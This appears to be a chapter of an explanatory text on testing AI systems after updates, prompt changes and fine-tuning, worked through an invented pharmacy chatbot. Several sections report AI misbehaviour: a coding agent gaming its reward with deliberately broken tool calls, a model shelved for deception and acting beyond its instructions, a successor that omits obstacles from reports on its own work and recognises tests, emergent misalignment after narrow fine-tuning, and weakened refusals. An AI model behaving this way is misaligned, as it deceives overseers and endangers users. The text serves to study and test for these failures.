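Changing a system prompt takes minutes and doesn't require retraining the model. On 14 May 2025 someone changed the prompt of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, to make it give a specific response on a political topic. That month Grok repeatedly brought up false claims of "white genocide" in South Africa. In a statement reproduced by VentureBeat, xAI called the change unauthorised. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, whoever made the change had got around the company's review process. xAI promised stricter checks, a team to monitor answers around the clock, and publication of its prompts.

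Less than two months later, on 7 July, an update to other parts of Grok's software reactivated some obsolete instructions. Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", and the update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the instructions that xAI blamed, which were not to fear offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone and context of the post Grok was answering, and to reply like a human and be engaging.

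A reviewer might well have approved the last two. Their effect depended on what users posted, because matching a post's tone is harmless when the post is friendly but not when it is extremist. xAI found the responsible lines only by removing instructions and seeing how the answers changed.

The company and its owner didn't quite agree on the cause. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reported that xAI blamed the prompt, not the underlying model. But Maginative (2025) quotes a post in which Musk said he had spent hours trying to fix Grok's political tone through the system prompt, and that too much "garbage" was coming from the model itself. Both may be right, since an instruction that is harmless with one set of weights can be harmful with another. A company that changes either the prompt or the model should therefore retest the two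 together. The July failure also shows that publishing or reviewing a prompt has limits, because the approved version on file may not be what the software sends. The pharmacy chain should therefore log the complete text that its model receives.

Even a carefully tested edit can lower quality. In April 2026 Anthropic added a line to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming assistant, limiting final answers to 100 words unless a task needed more. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. After complaints, engineers removed prompt lines one at a time and ran a wider set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. They withdrew the line four days after its release. The invented pharmacy prompt also tells the chatbot to be brief, which may lead it to leave out a warning about alcohol.

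### Faults in the software that runs the weights

In August and September 2025, three faults made Anthropic's Claude models worse, although nobody had changed the models' weights. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes the faults in unusual detail.

The first fault began on 5 August and sent 0.8% of requests for one model, Sonnet 4, to servers set up for much longer texts. On 29 August a routine change to how the company spread requests across its machines made this far more common, with 16% of requests misrouted in the worst hour. Once a message went to the wrong server, later messages in the same conversation were likely to go there too, so some customers had bad service for a long time while others noticed nothing.

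The second fault occasionally gave high probabilities to tokens that made no sense in context, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in answers to English questions. The third fault appeared when engineers removed a temporary patch. Since December 2024, the patch had stopped the software from sometimes discarding the most probable next token. The engineers thought they had fixed the cause, but removing the patch exposed a deeper bug in the compiler, the program that translates their code for the chips. The same prompt could then work on one request and fail on the next.

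Anthropic's tests didn't catch the degradation, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, which protected users but made the faults harder to reproduce. This kind of fault barely changes an average. Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot normally gives 1 dangerous answer in 1,000, and a fault makes dangerous answers ten times as likely for 0.8% of questions. The overall rate rises only to about 1.07 in 1,000.

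On 26 March 2026 Anthropic changed Claude Code to clear the model's old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour away. Because of a bug, the software kept clearing it on every later turn, and the assistant became forgetful and repetitive. The change had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of software test. InfoQ (2026) notes that Anthropic's staff were using different builds from the public, so even heavy use inside the company only partly tested the public version. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April. The bug did not affect customers who paid for direct access to the model, but pinning their version would not have protected them from the 2025 faults.

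### Learning from users

The worry that an AI system will learn bad behavior from the public goes back at least to Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in 2016. Users baited it into racist and antisemitic statements within 24 hours, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), and Microsoft took it down. Tay is an imperfect example of learning, because some of its worst posts only repeated what users had told it to say.

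Most current systems don't change their weights during a conversation. Instead, the developer collects records of use, trains a new version on them and releases it to everyone. In September 2025 the software company Cursor described doing this for its model that suggests a programmer's next edit. The training rewards suggestions that users accept and penalises those they reject. Releasing a version and collecting data on it took about two hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted a 28% higher share of them.

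In March 2026 Cursor reported that it was using the method to train its coding agent and could produce a new version about every five hours. Because the company had been discarding examples with a broken tool call, the agent learned to cheat by making broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided the penalty. Engineers noticed and changed the reward. Programmers can quickly see whether code works, but a customer who likes a reply about antidepressants may not find out for weeks that it was bad advice, so the pharmacy chain shouldn't train its chatbot on customers' acceptance alone.

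Stored memory changes a system without any training. The software saves facts from earlier conversations and gives them to the model in later ones, so two customers with the same question may get different answers. This is useful if the chatbot remembers that someone takes warfarin, but dangerous if a mother asks about her own headache and the chatbot applies what it saved last month about her toddler. OpenAI said in its account of the GPT-4o update that memory had worsened sycophancy in some cases, though it had no evidence of a general effect. A test with empty memories would miss such errors. The chain could invent a few dozen customer histories, some out of date or about the wrong person, and ask its test questions with each.

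### Change in behaviour or loss of ability?

Users often complain that a chatbot has got worse. In a famous early attempt to check, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of two OpenAI models. They initially reported that GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers had fallen from 97.6% to 2.4%. The share of its programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%.

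The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied that a change in behaviour is not the same as a loss of capability. Every number in the original test was prime. When they tried numbers that weren't prime, the March version still nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime", so neither was working out the answer. The programs failed largely because the June version wrapped its code in formatting marks, which the original researchers' check didn't remove.

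They were right about ability, but a change in behaviour alone can harm a business customer. A company whose software automatically ran code written by GPT-4 would have found in June that most of that code no longer worked.

More recent measurements come from users' own records and from the developers. InfoQ reported that during the Claude Code problems of 2026, a user named Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that the assistant had shifted from researching problems before editing files to editing first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. The symptoms she described closely matched Anthropic's later explanation, though it didn't confirm all her claims. One user's records also aren't enough to fully distinguish a change in the assistant from a change in the work.

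OpenAI's August document gives scores for several versions on the same difficult test sets, so the versions can be compared. Each score is the percentage of responses that were not unsafe.

| Subject | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant | May update | June update | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gore | 81.2 | 60.4 | 79.7 | 82.7 | 76.5 |
| Sexual content | 88.8 | 83.6 | 98.9 | 97.0 | 91.4 |
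| Extremism | 94.3 | 92.5 | 94.3 | 94.3 | 90.6 |
| Self-harm, standard test | 84.6 | 84.4 | 87.5 | 93.7 | 93.4 |

Scores moved in both directions, sometimes by a lot. The second, third and fourth columns are all for a model called GPT-5.5 Instant. The tests leave out the extra filters that OpenAI runs in ChatGPT, so users would have seen fewer unsafe replies than the table suggests. The table is still strong evidence that a newer version is not safer in every respect.

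### Why nobody can tell what changed

One result of this is what the philosopher Joshua Hatherley calls "update opacity", when even experts can't say why the current version of a model gives a different output from the previous version for the same input. Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, trace it to several causes. The information needed to explain the difference may not exist, because nobody kept the old version or logged the change. It may exist where the user can't get it, such as in another company's files. Or the user may have it but be unable to use it, as when a doctor has a technical report but is in the middle of seeing a patient.

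The pharmacy could suffer from all of these. The AI company knows that it retrained the model but not how this affected answers about ibuprofen. The chain can see that the answers differ but not why. Its pharmacists have learned from experience that the chatbot refers every question about warfarin to them. If an update makes it answer some of those questions itself, they will be relying on outdated knowledge, and their screens won't show the change.

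Ferrario and Hatherley propose thresholds for announcing changes, so that users hear about a change when it is large enough to affect how they should rely on the system. Announcing every change wouldn't help much, because people would stop reading the notices, and stopping all updates would leave the chatbot with last year's medical advice. With thresholds, the chain might tell its pharmacists at once if referrals for warfarin fell from 95% to 80%, but only log a switch to a faster stock checker. This is a sensible rule for anything the company already measures, but it would not have revealed GPT-4o's sycophancy, because OpenAI had no release test for it.

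Public records of updates are also limited. *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption* analyses 143 changelogs that five developers published between October 2023 and January 2025. It classes 61.1% of the updates as potentially increasing systemic risk and finds that only 4.8% concentrated on safety or security. The 61.1% figure is easy to misread because the category includes wider distribution, and the article's examples of significant updates include an iPhone app. Changelogs also contain only what the developer chose to include. OpenAI admitted that it gave too little information in its notes on the April 2025 update because it had expected the change to be subtle.

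### A regression test for the pharmacy chatbot

If the chain can't find out what changed, it can still check whether the chatbot got worse. A regression test compares the old and new versions on the same kinds of question to find anything the old one did better.

Suppose the old version gives 1 dangerous answer in 1,000 and the chain wants to know if the new one gives 2. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and wants an 80% chance (the test's "power") of detecting a real rise of that size. With old and new failure rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ and a separate random sample of questions for each version, the number of cases per version is roughly

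*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The 1.96 comes from the false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the power. Putting in 0.001 and 0.002 gives about 23,500 cases per version, or 47,000 answers in total, which would take a pharmacist nearly 800 hours to mark at one a minute. With 3,000 cases per version, enough for the single assessment, the chain would have less than a one-in-five chance of noticing that its chatbot had become twice as dangerous. Larger increases take far fewer cases to detect, with a rise from 1 to 10 in 1,000 needing only about 1,100 per version.

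Asking both versions the same questions can reduce the number of questions needed, because the chain then has to look only at those that one version fails and the other passes. If the versions were equally good, each would be equally likely to be the one that failed. Six such failures would all fall on the same version only about 3% of the time, so a result of six to nil is enough for an alarm. Suppose the new version repeats every old mistake and adds one more per 1,000 questions. Then 7,900 questions, a third of the earlier number, give an 80% chance of at least six new failures. But if the two versions fail on unrelated questions, the chain again needs about 23,500. Random variation between answers moves the number needed towards 23,500, because a question that is failed only occasionally will rarely be failed by both versions.

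Here is an invented result for 8,000 questions, after the chain added an 80-word limit to its prompt.

| | New version safe | New version dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Old version safe | 7,984 | 9 |
| Old version dangerous | 1 | 6 |

The old version failed 7 times and the new one 15. The two versions differed on ten questions, and the new one failed nine of them. A split that uneven would happen by chance only about 2% of the time. The pharmacists can also read the nine answers. If seven of them lack a warning that the old version gave, the word limit is the likely cause.

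Reusing the questions is risky because staff who see the nine failures will adjust the prompt until those questions pass, which may not improve the answers to similar questions outside the set. The chain should therefore keep some questions hidden from whoever writes the prompt.

A test set made from past failures is misleading in another way. Suppose a chatbot gets each of 1,000 awkward questions wrong 10% of the time. If staff ask each question once and keep the failures, they will have about 100. When they ask those again, the unchanged chatbot will fail only about ten, which looks like a 90% improvement. Running the old version again alongside the new one removes this false improvement, but the set will still cover the old version's weak spots better than the new one's. OpenAI built the difficult test sets in its August document around cases that its existing models handled badly, so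 those sets may partly share this fault.

A company should also be careful about what it concludes when a test finds no significant decline. OpenAI calls GPT-5.6 Sol "comparable" to its predecessor on extremism, meaning that the fall in acceptable responses from 94.3% to 90.6% was not statistically significant. The published scores would fit a test of only 53 conversations, with 50 acceptable responses from the old version and 48 from the new one. A test that small could reveal only a large decline. It is safer to decide in advance how much worse a new version may be, and to release it only if the test rules out a larger decline.

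Detecting a rise of only 0.1 dangerous answers per 1,000 would take more than 1.6 million cases per version, so the chain should also compare each new version with the one it first approved, in case small increases have added up. If the chain rents the model, it needs to keep the first version's answers for this comparison, because that version may no longer be available.

### How much old evidence carries over

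Repeating every test after every change would be so expensive that companies would stop either improving their systems or testing them. Nearly all of them therefore rely on some old evidence. OpenAI's *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) described the safety measures for GPT-5.2 as "largely the same" as those in two earlier documents. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in October, covers a new model, GPT-6.1 Terra, and has its own sections on health, robustness and alignment.

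*Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption* defends this in principle. It argues that new features or platforms should require a full new assessment, but an update that adds no capabilities and weakens no safeguards shouldn't. It concedes that showing an update belongs in the second group is difficult. OpenAI expected the April 2025 update to be subtle, so a rule based on the developer's expectations would have exempted it from a full assessment. When the law requires a new assessment is a separate question.

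Suppose the March version of the pharmacy chatbot passed 3,000 tests without a dangerous answer and the April version has passed 300. If the two behave identically, the chain has 3,300 clean tests and can claim a failure rate below about 0.9 in 1,000. If the March results are irrelevant to April, only the 300 newer tests count and the limit rises to 10 in 1,000. Statisticians can give old results partial weight, and at half weight the limit is about 1.7 in 1,000. Someone has to justify that weight from knowledge of what changed or from a direct comparison of the two versions, because the March results alone can't determine it.

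For the pharmacy, a reasonable starting point would look like this.

| Change | What probably carries over | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| Faster stock checker | Results on medical advice | Stock questions, and whether the model still calls the tool correctly |
| One revised leaflet | Results on unrelated medicines | Every question for which the software retrieves that leaflet |
| New line in the system prompt | Very little until a comparison supports it | The full regression test |
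| Retrained or replaced model | The questions, the marking guide and the list of past failures | Everything |
| New serving software | Most results, if outputs still match saved ones | A large sample of outputs, including long conversations |

Old evidence can turn out to be wrong even when the model stays the same. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and, according to the model's change log, corrected its health scores that month because the company had set up the test incorrectly. It also revised some of its alignment tests and scored the model again. OpenAI (2026) published both corrections, which helps anyone who had relied on the earlier figures. A company that had reused the first health scores for a new version would have repeated the mistake.

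### The version OpenAI didn't release

Tests before release do sometimes stop a version. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without asking for further directions (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

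GPT-6 Astra had come out only that month. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, says that people expected the new version to be a major improvement, especially at working without human help. Although it was only a few weeks newer and had nearly the same name, it was different enough to fail where its predecessor had passed. This is a good reason not to assume that results about one version's behaviour apply to the next.

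The decision also compares well with the one in April 2025, when OpenAI let favourable ratings outweigh its testers' doubts. It is weaker evidence that release testing works in general, because OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and judged the result itself, and one rejected version doesn't show how many bad ones pass.

The next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that the model performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its own work. OpenAI had also found it less resistant to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), and adjusted when it refuses high-risk requests. Mowshowitz argues that similar scores mean alignment is falling behind, because he expects the tests to become more misleading and alignment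 to get harder.

The new version also showed more signs of recognising tests than the old one. A regression test depends on both versions treating the questions the same way. If the new version behaves better whenever it detects a test, and detects more tests than the old one, it can match the old score and still behave worse in use.

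## Checking what customers' fine-tuning does

OpenAI could shelve GPT-6.1 Astra because it tested the model before customers could use it. When a customer fine-tunes a model, the customer decides whether to test the result, and usually knows much less about the model than the company that built it. Suppose the pharmacy chain fine-tunes its rented model on 20,000 old conversations between customers and pharmacists, so that its chatbot answers more like its staff. The AI company ran its safety tests before this training, and experiments since 2023 give good reason to doubt that the results still apply.

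### How fine-tuning changes the weights

Each training example consists of a system prompt *s*, a customer's message *u* and the reply *a* that the chain wants. If *θ* stands for the original weights, fine-tuning looks for a change Δ*θ* that makes this sum as small as possible:

Σ −log *p*(*a*ᵢ | *s*ᵢ, *u*ᵢ; *θ* + Δ*θ*)

Here *p* is the probability that the changed model gives the wanted reply, so the sum falls as those replies become more likely. The software works through the examples in small batches and adjusts the weights slightly after each batch. The learning rate sets the size of the adjustments.

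Nothing in the training objective rewards the model for continuing to refuse questions about lethal doses, or for staying honest about subjects the customer's examples don't mention. But the same weights produce its answers on every subject, so an adjustment that improves replies about hay fever also changes how the model computes all its other replies, usually slightly but sometimes a lot.

Many customers use a cheaper method called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on. A model stores its weights in large tables. If one of these, *W*, has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, the adapter adds the product of two much narrower tables:

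*W*′ = *W* + *c* × *BA*

*B* has 4,096 rows and *r* columns, *A* has *r* rows and 4,096 columns, and *c* is a fixed scaling number. With *r* = 32, the adapter has about 262,000 numbers to train instead of 16.8 million, or 1.6% as many. A customer who has the files can remove the adapter to get the original model back, which makes it easy to compare the original with the fine-tuned version. But a small adapter can have a large effect, because it is used in calculating every token.

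### Harmless examples can weaken refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues ran the classic experiment in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023). They fine-tuned two models on Alpaca and Dolly, public collections of ordinary instructions and helpful answers. Before and after fine-tuning, they gave the models 330 harmful requests of kinds the developers' policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored each response from 1 to 5, and the table shows the share that got the worst score.

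| Model and training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama 2, Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama 2, Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

Safety got worse in every case, although the training had a purely practical purpose. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally did more damage. The models remained good at ordinary tasks, so a customer who tested only those tasks would not have noticed the decline in safety.

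Those models are long obsolete, but newer ones have the same problem. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that models that had answered almost no harmful requests answered up to 85.7% of them after training on 100 harmless examples. Their accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10%. The 85.7% is a worst case, and the researchers had done the safety training themselves on the model they analysed most closely, so a commercial model may be more robust. *Beyond Token-Level Guidance* (2026) notes that other researchers have seen safety decline in models adapted to finance, law and biomedicine, which would include the pharmacy's chatbot.

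To find the cause, Guo and colleagues also measured how strongly the model's internal activity favoured words of refusal or words of compliance at each layer. After fine-tuning, the refusal signal still grew from layer to layer, but the compliance signal rose earlier and ended up stronger. When they swapped the final layer's activity between the safe and the fine-tuned model, the balance between refusal and compliance largely switched too. They conclude that the fine-tuned model still represents a request as harmful, but that this no longer leads to a refusal.

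This explanation may be incomplete. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several others, including that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of a reply, and that a small share of the weights accounts for most of the training's effect. These explanations are compatible, and all suggest that refusals depend on a rather small part of what the model has learned.

### Bad examples on one subject can spread to others

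In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues describe an effect researchers call emergent misalignment, which they first reported in February 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with code that contained a security flaw and no warning about it. The resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also began giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. When a user complained about their husband, for example, it suggested having him killed. On eight selected questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, meaning harmful or hostile to people, compared with none from the original GPT-4o.

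The controls make the result more convincing. Models trained in much the same way on secure code did not behave like this. Neither did models trained to comply with harmful requests, or models trained on the same insecure code in examples where the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the apparent intention behind the answers matters more than their content. The models trained on insecure code still typically refused openly harmful requests, so a test of refusals would have missed the problem.

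The 20% rate comes from eight questions that the researchers picked because they gave interesting answers. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%, as Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*. Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open-weight models with 240 prompts, and trained each open-weight model twice on insecure code and twice on secure code. GPT-4o showed the effect again, but only two of the 12 open-weight models showed it in both runs, and each had more than 200 billion weights.

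A broader test found the effect in smaller models too. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets and measured eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and dangerous content. For each behaviour they calculated

(rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

so that 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible result. A rise in deception from 50% to 75% would score 0.5. They left out test questions on the subject of the training, and for 12 of the datasets they trained a control on the same questions with good answers. The controls barely changed.

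| Model | Average change over eight behaviours |
|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.565 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.306 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.236 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.079 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.001 |

The two newest models, in the bottom rows, were the least affected of the eight, but it is too early to conclude that developers have solved the problem. Gemma 4 still scored 0.425 on deception, though deception was already common in the models before training. Qwen3.8 may have been less affected simply because the adapters changed the attention calculation in only 16 of its 64 layers. Ministral also lost some general ability, which may account for part of its high score.

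Domingues and colleagues found no clear link between a model's size and its susceptibility to misalignment, which seems to contradict Schreiber and Goldstein. The difference may come from the training data. The models that Domingues and colleagues trained on insecure code gave no misaligned answers, on average, to Betley's eight questions. When Schreiber and Goldstein used reckless medical advice instead, all 12 of their models became more misaligned, partly because medical advice overlaps with test questions about safety. The pharmacy has more reason to worry about bad medical answers than about insecure code, the better-known example.

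One explanation for the spread is that a model learns many kinds of speaker from its original training data, and fine-tuning it on reckless answers about one subject pushes it towards a reckless speaker on all subjects. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) tested this on a Qwen model with 14 billion weights. Before any fine-tuning, Nadaf gave the model the same text twice, attributed first to a reckless speaker and then to a cautious one. The difference in the model's internal activity between the two cases followed a similar pattern in four unrelated subjects.

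Blocking that pattern during training on bad advice cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking a random pattern of the same size changed nothing. Adding the pattern to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. This is strong causal evidence, but it comes from only one model, and the blocking also stopped that model from learning its narrow task. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports a compatible finding that narrow training shifted a model's activity in similar ways on training questions and unrelated ones.

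### How well the remedies work

The simplest remedy is to mix examples of proper refusals into the training data. When Qi and colleagues added 250 of them to the Alpaca data, the share of GPT-3.5 responses with the worst score fell from 31.8% to 21.8%. Adding more made little difference (19.7% with 500 and 22.1% with 1,000), and the share never returned to the model's original 5.5%. Guo and colleagues, however, found that a few safety examples could restore refusals, which fits their view that the model still detects harmful requests.

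Good data can also hide a problem without removing it. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model answered ordinary questions normally. But when a user was bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none for a user bored on a road trip. When the training data was 20% insecure code and the rest ordinary chat, the rate was below 0.4% on the standard questions but 22.3% when the instructions asked for answers formatted like code. Training on 10,000 good examples after the bad ones didn't fully remove the effect. Dubiński and colleagues also found the effect after training on insecure code that users had asked for, which weakens one of the original controls.

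Stopping training early or lowering the learning rate reduces misalignment in some cases. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their open-weight models during training on insecure code. In five of the seven runs that produced misalignment, stopping earlier could have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the new skill. They had no such copies of GPT-4o, but a much lower learning rate removed 76.5% of its misalignment and kept 97.7% of the skill. When the training data was reckless medical advice, stopping early never prevented misalignment while keeping at least 90% of the skill. Betley and colleagues are more sceptical of early stopping because their model was still improving at its task after the misalignment had begun.

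Low-rank adapters also offer limited protection. According to Guo and colleagues, they reduce the early loss of refusals, but this benefit shrinks as the training set grows. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) describes a method called SafeLoRA, which compares a model's weights before and after safety training and corrects the parts of an adapter that depart too far from the direction in which that training moved the weights. This requires both sets of weights, so the pharmacy would have to ask the AI company to do it.

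The chain should screen the training data to remove openly harmful examples, but screening won't catch harmless examples that weaken refusals. Guo and colleagues compared the examples that conflicted most with the safety training, those that conflicted least and a random selection, and all three did similar damage. So the chain can't count on fixing the problem by deleting a few odd conversations.

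### The same recipe can produce different models

A customer who fine-tunes the same model twice on the same data can get one model that works and one that doesn't. The two runs may use different random seeds, the numbers that determine random choices such as the order of the training examples, and in some cases that difference is enough to make training fail.

Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, measured how often this happens. They use the word "recipe" for everything except chance that determines the outcome, including the base model, the data, the settings and the software. They trained nine models to detect false answers, using four amounts of training data for each, and ran each of the 36 recipes 59 times, for a total of 2,124 runs. They counted a run as a failure if its accuracy, averaged over true and false answers, was below 70%. Guessing would score 50%.

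With one recipe, most runs scored about 97%, but 12 of the 59 failed, and several of those scored close to the level of guessing. The average was 88%, but almost no run got that score. Of the 27 recipes with an average above the bar, 15 failed in more than one run in ten. Most of these models are small and old by current standards, and all did a narrow job, so the pharmacy shouldn't expect the same figures. But a 14-billion-weight Qwen model that wrote out answers also failed in 7 of 59 runs.

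Choi and colleagues propose that whoever trains a model should publish a recipe card stating the threshold for passing, the number of training runs, the number that failed, and an upper limit on the recipe's failure rate. The limit uses the same formula as a test with no failures, but counts training runs instead of answers. Because 0.9^22 is just under 10%, 22 runs without a failure support the claim, at 90% confidence, that the recipe fails less than one time in ten.

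A claim about the recipe differs from a claim about a checkpoint, which is a single saved copy of the weights. For the pharmacy chain, a claim about a checkpoint might be that fewer than 1 in 1,000 of its answers are dangerous. A claim about the recipe might be that at most one in ten of the chatbots it produces will fall short of a stated standard. If the chain trains once and keeps the file, it mainly needs the claim about the checkpoint. If it retrains every quarter, or the AI company runs one recipe for 200 pharmacies, the claim about the recipe matters as well. A recipe that fails one time in five would give about 40 of those pharmacies a bad chatbot, and each pharmacy would have to find out for itself whether it had one.

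The chain can't judge a recipe by whether every chatbot gives 3,000 answers without a dangerous one, though. Marking that many answers from each of 22 chatbots would take 1,100 hours. Even a good chatbot can have a one-in-four chance of failing that test by bad luck, so 22 good ones would all pass only about once in 700 attempts. The chain should judge the recipe with a coarser test that takes less time to mark, and save the long test for the version it means to release.

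A recipe card also applies only to the data it is based on. One recipe had no failures in 59 runs on questions and answers, but when Choi and colleagues used the same procedure on dialogues, 20 of 29 runs failed. The pharmacy could therefore learn little about fine-tuning on its own data from the AI company's experience with other customers' data.

### Thousands of modified models, few published tests

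In October 2026, Choi and colleagues drew a sample from the 5,000 most downloaded fine-tuned language models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The total number of fine-tuned models must be higher, because the 5,000 exclude less popular models on the site and every model that a company fine-tunes privately, as the pharmacy would. Marking 3,000 test answers from each of just those 5,000 models would take 250,000 hours, about 150 years of one person's working time.

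The survey covered the documentation of 300 of these models. Only 48 of the 100 most downloaded came with any test results. Only three of the 300 had results from more than one run, and none had a failure rate for the training. The survey didn't count safety tests separately, so it doesn't show how many makers repeated the original ones. But half of a random sample used an automatic template, which fills in the training settings and the test score of a single run.

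Makers have several likely reasons for not repeating the safety tests. They fine-tune a model to do a job, so they measure how well it does that. Qi and colleagues warn that customers may put too much trust in the original model's safety. The original tests may be unavailable, since a published list of harmful requests could help people misuse models. Qi and colleagues withheld their own list partly for that reason. A maker who does test and finds a problem gains little by publishing it.

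Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, propose dividing the testing. The original model's provider would test it under general conditions with standard benchmarks, and the customer would test the modified version in the setting where it will be used. They also recommend keeping the original version, so that investigators can check whether it gives the same bad answer as the modified one. The division is sensible, but it can leave the fine-tuned model's refusals untested. The AI company tested refusals before fine-tuning changed the model, and the pharmacy chain may think it only needs to test questions about medicines. The chain should ask the AI company to rerun its refusal tests on the fine-tuned model.

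### Checks for the pharmacy's fine-tuned chatbot

Old conversations differ from what the chatbot will face, even though they look like ideal training data. A pharmacist who wrote "that's fine with your tablets" may have had the customer's records open, and a chatbot could learn to give the same reassurance without checking. Some of the advice will be out of date, and customers' names and illnesses must be removed before training. The archive probably also contains few refusals.

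The chain should run every test on the original model first, because otherwise it won't know what the training changed.

| Check | What it can find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacists read a random sample of the conversations | Common errors, old doses, private details | Rare errors, and harm from conversations with no errors |
| Regression test on customers' questions | Better or worse advice about medicines | Changes in rare requests and on other subjects |
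| Requests that the chatbot should refuse | Weakened refusals | Harmful answers to innocent questions |
| Open questions unrelated to medicines | Broad misalignment | Misalignment that only appears in pharmacy conversations |
| Open questions worded like the training conversations | Some of that hidden misalignment | Cues that nobody thought to try |
| Several training runs with new seeds | An unreliable recipe | Faults that all the runs share |

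The sample in the first row gives only moderate assurance. If pharmacists read 300 conversations and find no bad advice, up to 1% of the archive, or 200 conversations, could still contain some. That is a much smaller share than in the experiments on hidden misalignment, and honest mistakes are scattered, whereas every fish recipe was poisonous. The pharmacy's risk is therefore probably lower, but no experiment here has measured it.

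If a check finds a problem, the chain could train a second model on the same questions with answers that pharmacists have corrected. If the problem disappears, the old answers caused it. If it remains, the training process is more likely the cause, and the chain could try a lower learning rate or add examples of refusals.

### Is most fine-tuning harmless?

A company whose business is fine-tuning models might object that all this makes a useful tool sound dangerous. Fine-tuning often works very well. Epic's sepsis model and the collapsed-lung model in Boston both improved after training on data from local patients. In the study by Domingues and colleagues, the control models, which learned from good answers, showed almost no worrying changes.

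The objection is largely right about broad misalignment, which in these experiments came mostly from deliberately bad training data. If the pharmacy's conversations are sound, its chatbot is unlikely to start recommending murder. The medical successes are less reassuring about whether a fine-tuned chatbot will still refuse harmful requests, because a model that scores sepsis risk doesn't refuse requests in the first place.

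The evidence conflicts on whether harmless fine-tuning weakens a chatbot's refusals. Such training did little damage in the controls but a great deal in the study by Guo and colleagues. The difference may come from the training method, since the controls used low-rank adapters and a low learning rate, and both seem to help preserve refusals. A careful customer can therefore probably keep most of a model's refusals, but has to test them to be sure.

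An average improvement can also hide this kind of damage. Suppose the chatbot gets 10,000 questions a day, including 20 it should refuse, and fine-tuning cuts its wrong answers from 3% to 2%, or 100 fewer a day. If it starts answering 16% of the questions it should refuse, as Llama 2 did after the Alpaca training, it will give about three such answers a day. A test of 3,000 questions in the same proportions would include only six it should refuse, and it would have a one-in-three chance of refusing them all. A separate test of 30 such questions would reveal the problem more than 99% of the time and take a pharmacist half an hour to mark.

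The chain could also try to get the tone it wants from the system prompt and a few sample replies. It would still need to run the full regression test, but the weights wouldn't change, so the AI company's evidence about them would still apply.

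## Deciding when a changed system needs a new assessment

The pharmacy chain can use a regression test to check whether a change made its chatbot worse. It must still find out whether it may release the new version without a new assessment. That depends on the law, and often on which changes the chain announced at the first assessment.

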